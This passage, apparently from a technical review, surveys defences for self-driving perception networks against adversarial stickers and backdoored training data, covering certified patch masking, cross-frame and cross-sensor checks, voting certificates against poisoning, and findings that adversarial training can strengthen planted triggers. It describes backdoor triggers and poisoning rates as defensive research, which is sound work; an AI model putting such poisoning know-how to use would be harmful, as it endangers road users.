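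The proof does not depend on how the network was trained. If a network has a backdoor and a clean sign passes all 666 checks, a sticker of the assumed size cannot change the network's answer, even if the sticker is the trigger. This follows from the certificate, though Saxena and colleagues did not test a network with a backdoor. The certificate covers only one sticker of the assumed size, so it does not protect against triggers such as two cones, a muddy road or a rotated sign.

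Engineers compute a certificate from a clean test image and its correct label, and a car on the road has neither. The 60% is therefore an estimate for similar signs, and the car cannot tell whether the certificate would cover the sign ahead. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that the system will raise an alarm rather than recover the correct label. *MRCert* (2026) reports that the masking methods for it also give no guarantee after deployment. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that the best of these methods fails to certify one in four ImageNet images.

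For object detectors, the best-known certified method is ObjectSeeker, which also hides parts of the image and defends against patches that make the detector miss objects. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that it raised certified robustness by 10 to 40 points over earlier methods and lowered clean performance by about 1%. But it is less effective when the patch overlaps the object, according to *AdROD*, and a sticker on a sign overlaps the sign. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) adds that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

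In that comparison, PAD and NutNet, which offer no guarantee, did better than the certified defences, with average precision above 80% for one, two or three patches. These results may not carry over to roads. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard, another uncertified defence, on driving datasets. PAD often missed the patch or mistook buildings behind pedestrians for one. NAPGuard's average precision at locating patches was 50% lower than on the dataset it was trained on, and 80% lower under a stricter measure.

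### Checks across frames and sensors

Some defences compare pieces of information that should agree. *AD²* (2026) looks for attacks in pairs of consecutive images from three cameras, recorded at 20 images per second in the CARLA driving simulator. The detector was trained on three known camera attacks and tested on the same three along a different route, so the test does not measure how well it detects unfamiliar attacks, which might look different. One version of *AdROD* uses changes over time to locate adversarial patches, and it located them more precisely than a version that relies on the network's uncertainty.

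Comparing a network's outputs across frames works best against intermittent interference. A sticker or a cone stays in place, so the network can make the same mistake in every frame, and the comparison will show no discrepancy. Comparing sensors helps more, as long as at least one sensor is reliable and, for backdoors, each sensor's network was trained on separate data. Li and colleagues list the fragility of sensor fusion among the field's overlooked challenges.

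### What each defence needs and guarantees

| Defence | What the defender needs | Guarantee | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trusted training data, several times the computing | None | 90% to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 |
| Randomized smoothing | Many noisy runs per image | Same answer within a small radius | Falls as noise increases |
| Patch masking | Up to 666 runs per image | Right answer on certified images despite one small patch | 99.2% to 93.7% on traffic signs |
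| Consistency checks | Sources that fail independently | None | Unchanged, apart from false alarms |
| Backdoor scan | Clean images or similar reference networks | None | Unchanged |

Neither a clean backdoor scan nor a high score against adversarial examples is a substitute for the other. A model with one of the keyed backdoors described in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* could look robust in every published search for adversarial examples, because nobody without the key can feasibly find the inputs that activate the backdoor.

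### Can anyone certify a network against poisoned data?

Certificates against poisoning exist, and most work by voting. The developer splits the training data into, say, 100 parts and trains a separate network on each. Each poisoned image an attacker adds ends up in one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 90 networks output "stop", 39 poisoned images still leave a majority of at least 51.

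*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines this with randomized smoothing, so that one certificate covers changes to both the training data and the test image. For two classes, N networks and R poisoned images, its theorem works out to a certified radius of

$$\rho = \sigma \left[ \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_1 - q}{1 - q}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{0.5}{1 - q}\right) \right], \qquad q = \frac{R}{N}$$

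With no poisoned images, this is the ordinary radius of 0.32 from the earlier example. With 100 networks, it falls to 0.27 for 10 poisoned images and to zero for 40. The guarantee covers only triggers that fit within the radius, so it still doesn't cover a yellow note at a distance of 4.3. The voting part doesn't need this limit, because any trigger fails if too few votes can change to alter the result.

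Voting needs more networks as the number of poisoned images grows, because the certificate can never cover more than half as many poisoned images as there are networks. In the earlier example of a million frames with 5,000 poisoned ones, a developer would need more than 10,000 networks, each trained on fewer than 100 frames. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) objects more generally that these methods can require thousands of models, all of which have to run for every prediction, and far more data than one classifier needs.

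Other certificates are computed from a single training run. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes bounds on how much poisoning can affect the result and cites the lane-detection backdoor with traffic cones as a motivation. The bounds are sound, so anything they certify is true, but they may fail to certify a safe model. The 2026 paper also certifies training that clips each example's influence and adds noise, but the developer must train many models to compute the guarantee.

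Its experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Certificates against test-time patches exist for object detection and segmentation, but no certificate against poisoning appears to exist yet for either task or for lane detection. Reese and colleagues write that repair methods with provable guarantees would be a major advance.

### Does one kind of robustness weaken the other?

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a backdoor easier to plant. They poisoned 5% of the training images with a small sticker, left all the labels correct, and compared the two kinds of training. The backdoor's success rates, in percent, were:

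| Dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 65.4 |

A training method that gives certified robustness had the same effect. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it raised the attack's success rate from 81.8% to 100% and cut clean accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%. According to the researchers, this happens because adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint, fragile patterns, so it depends more on clear, visible features, such as a sticker that always appears with one label.

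Adversarial robustness is not the only factor that affects backdoor success. On CIFAR-10, one modified network had no adversarial robustness and a backdoor success rate of 99.6%. The paper was published at NeurIPS 2020, where reviewers publicly objected to its framing. They thought the experiments showed only that robust models pick up triggers more readily when the poisoned images have correct labels.

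Gao and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depended on how it changed the training images. When it altered each pixel's brightness slightly, the backdoor became stronger as the limit on the change rose to 12 of 255 levels. At 16 levels, the attack success rate dropped to nearly 0%, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Moving pixels slightly worked much better against sticker triggers. On CIFAR-10, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.2%. Random distortions that reduced accuracy by about the same amount left a success rate of 45%. Triggers blended into the whole image still worked after training with moved pixels but not after training with brightness changes, so Gao and colleagues combined the two methods. Across seven attacks, the combination gave an average success rate of 2.4% and an accuracy of 81.6%.

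*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) contradicts Weng and colleagues more directly. The backdoor always worked after normal training, but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the adversarially trained network's error on its training set rose from 2% to 7%. That increase equals the poisoned share, which suggests the network never learned the poisoned images.

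These results probably differ because of what the allowed set $\mathcal{B}$ contains. If it includes something like the trigger, the training algorithm adds the trigger to stop signs and keeps the label "stop", which contradicts the backdoor. If it doesn't, the network stops using fragile cues and relies more on the trigger. In driving, this fits the rotated-sign attack, which random rotations during training weakened. The pixel-moving method may not help when the trigger is two traffic cones, because a slight distortion leaves both cones recognisable. All of these experiments used classifiers, and none used driving data. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) nevertheless summarises the research as generally finding that robustness to some adversarial attacks can increase vulnerability to backdoors.

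Pang and colleagues tested adversarial training as a repair for attacks that change both the model and the input. On a skin cancer dataset, it worked well against ordinary adversarial examples, which then succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the combined attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time with input changes about 30 times smaller. They ran the same experiment on German traffic signs, allowing both attacks equally large changes, and concluded that adversarial training is generally ineffective against the combined attack.

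Adversarial training may also affect backdoor scanners. In the TrojAI contest, it was sometimes associated with false alarms on clean models, and *Odyssey* (2020) reports that its backdoor detector did worst on adversarially trained models from that contest, partly because it had only five images per class. Weng and colleagues found the opposite for Neural Cleanse, which searches for the trigger and then trains it away. On CIFAR-10, a complex trigger still succeeded 39.3% of the time after this treatment in a normally trained network, but only 1.2% of the time in an adversarially trained one. The poisoned images had false labels in the first case and correct labels in the second, so the improvement may not come from adversarial training alone.

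### Measures that help against both attacks

Patch masking defends against small stickers, whether they are adversarial patches or Trojan triggers. A second network trained on separate data, ideally from another sensor, can expose errors caused by either attack, as can a map of permanent signs. Some run-time filters may also work against both. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) reuses adversarial-example detectors to catch triggered inputs, based on similarities between the two.

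Label audits, records of where data came from, model scans and retraining on clean data help against backdoors but do almost nothing against adversarial examples. Randomized smoothing and adversarial training on small input changes mainly help against adversarial examples, because most physical triggers are larger than the changes these methods are designed to handle. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, run-time filters and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough.

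A carmaker that plans to use adversarial training should screen its data for triggers first, since the training may strengthen any that are already there. It should also set its scanner's cut-off using clean networks that have had the same adversarial training, or it may reject good models.
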